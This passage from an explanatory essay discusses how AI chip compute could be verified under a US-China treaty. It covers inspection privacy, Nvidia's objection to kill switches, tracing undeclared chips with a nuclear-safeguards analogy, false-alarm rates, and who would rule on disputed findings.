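Inspectors who count a rival's chips learn how much compute it has and perhaps how the chips are connected. Checking the workloads could also expose code, data and models. Baker and colleagues propose verifying only projects that use thousands of chips for several months, and analyzing sensitive records on secure computers that release only the result. Pinging chips reveals less than visiting them, because a ping can give a general location without showing anyone the inside of a building. But the less inspectors reveal, the more everyone else has to trust them, as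 readers of METR's redacted report on Anthropic already had to.

China has more reason to distrust chips that report to their maker because the main supplier is American. China's top cybersecurity regulator called Nvidia in to ask whether its products contained backdoors that would let the United States bypass their security, according to The American Bazaar. In July 2026, Beijing denounced the chip measures that Congress was considering for the defense bill as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026).

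Nvidia opposes remote shutdown for a related reason. *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (Export Compliance Daily, 2025) reports that the company said in August 2025 that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors," because hackers could exploit them. Huizenga's text reflects this concern and does not direct the government to require kill switches. A location check is much less intrusive than a kill switch, but a Chinese buyer would still have to trust that the American software does only what its maker claims.

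External devices attached to the chips might be more acceptable, since engineers from both countries could examine them before installation. Baker and colleagues also recommend that several parties approve any enforcement action, so that no government could use the system to switch off a rival's data centers. Reciprocity is probably the harder political condition, since China is unlikely to accept inspectors if chips in the United States remain exempt.

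### Chips sold before tracking began

A material balance can't reveal chips that were missing from the first declaration. If a country leaves out 500,000 H100e, its recorded and counted stocks will both be too low by that amount, so no later balance will show a discrepancy.

Nuclear inspectors had a similar problem in South Africa, which joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991 after years of secretly producing bomb material. They used the plants' old operating records to reconstruct how much uranium South Africa could have enriched, then compared this with its declaration. For chips, inspectors could start from the makers' production and sales records and look for chips that nobody had declared or scrapped. This should work better than the outside estimate that left roughly a million H100e untraced, because chipmakers have records that analysts have never seen. But a maker usually knows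 only the first buyer, who may have sold the chips years ago.

Scher and colleagues would combine sales records with compulsory reporting, whistleblowers, power monitoring and challenge inspections. Owners of smuggled chips would have a strong incentive not to report them, since doing so would amount to confessing. An amnesty for chips declared before a deadline might reveal more of them than a search would.

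Older chips would be harder to monitor even after inspectors found them, because many lack the security features that on-chip checks require. External devices might solve this, but Koopmanschap and Barten consider it an open question whether such devices could cover every case. Where monitoring did not work, the draft treaty would require the chips to be switched off, and inspectors would check that they stayed off.

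### Disputed findings

Even an accurate system would produce disputes. If inspectors calculated 50 separate balances a year, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, they would expect two or three false alarms and have a 92% chance of at least one. An alarm should therefore lead first to a recount and then to a visit, and the parties would need to agree in advance on who could declare a violation.

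Nobody has that role in the Megaspeed case. Nvidia, which sold the chips, also counted them. On December 1, 2026, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told members of Congress in a written statement that Megaspeed "did not divert chips to China, to the best of my knowledge." *Willful blindness* (Curi, 2026) reports that lawmakers then questioned him for 12 hours, including about a relationship with Megaspeed's Alice Huang, and that many of their questions remained unanswered. A senior Republican said Jensen Huang had "recanted" the position that there had been little or no smuggling. Congress can question an executive under oath, but it cannot establish how many chips are in Malaysia that way.

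The IAEA separates inspection from judgment. Inspectors report to a board of member governments, which votes on whether a country has broken its obligations and can refer the case to the United Nations Security Council. Referral does not guarantee compliance. In April 1993 the board found North Korea in violation, and the Security Council called on the country to comply but did not force it to open the two sites inspectors had asked to visit.

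The draft treaty would give the decision to an Executive Council whose first members would be the United States and China. If one accused the other, no third member could cast a deciding vote. Scher and colleagues partly anticipate this, because they want each country to verify compliance independently and to its own satisfaction. Each would then rely heavily on its own intelligence agencies, and Baker and colleagues warn that third parties find such evidence harder to check. Other governments could more easily check a commercial satellite image or a rack's serial number, because they could buy the same image or ask the manufacturer where it had sent the rack.
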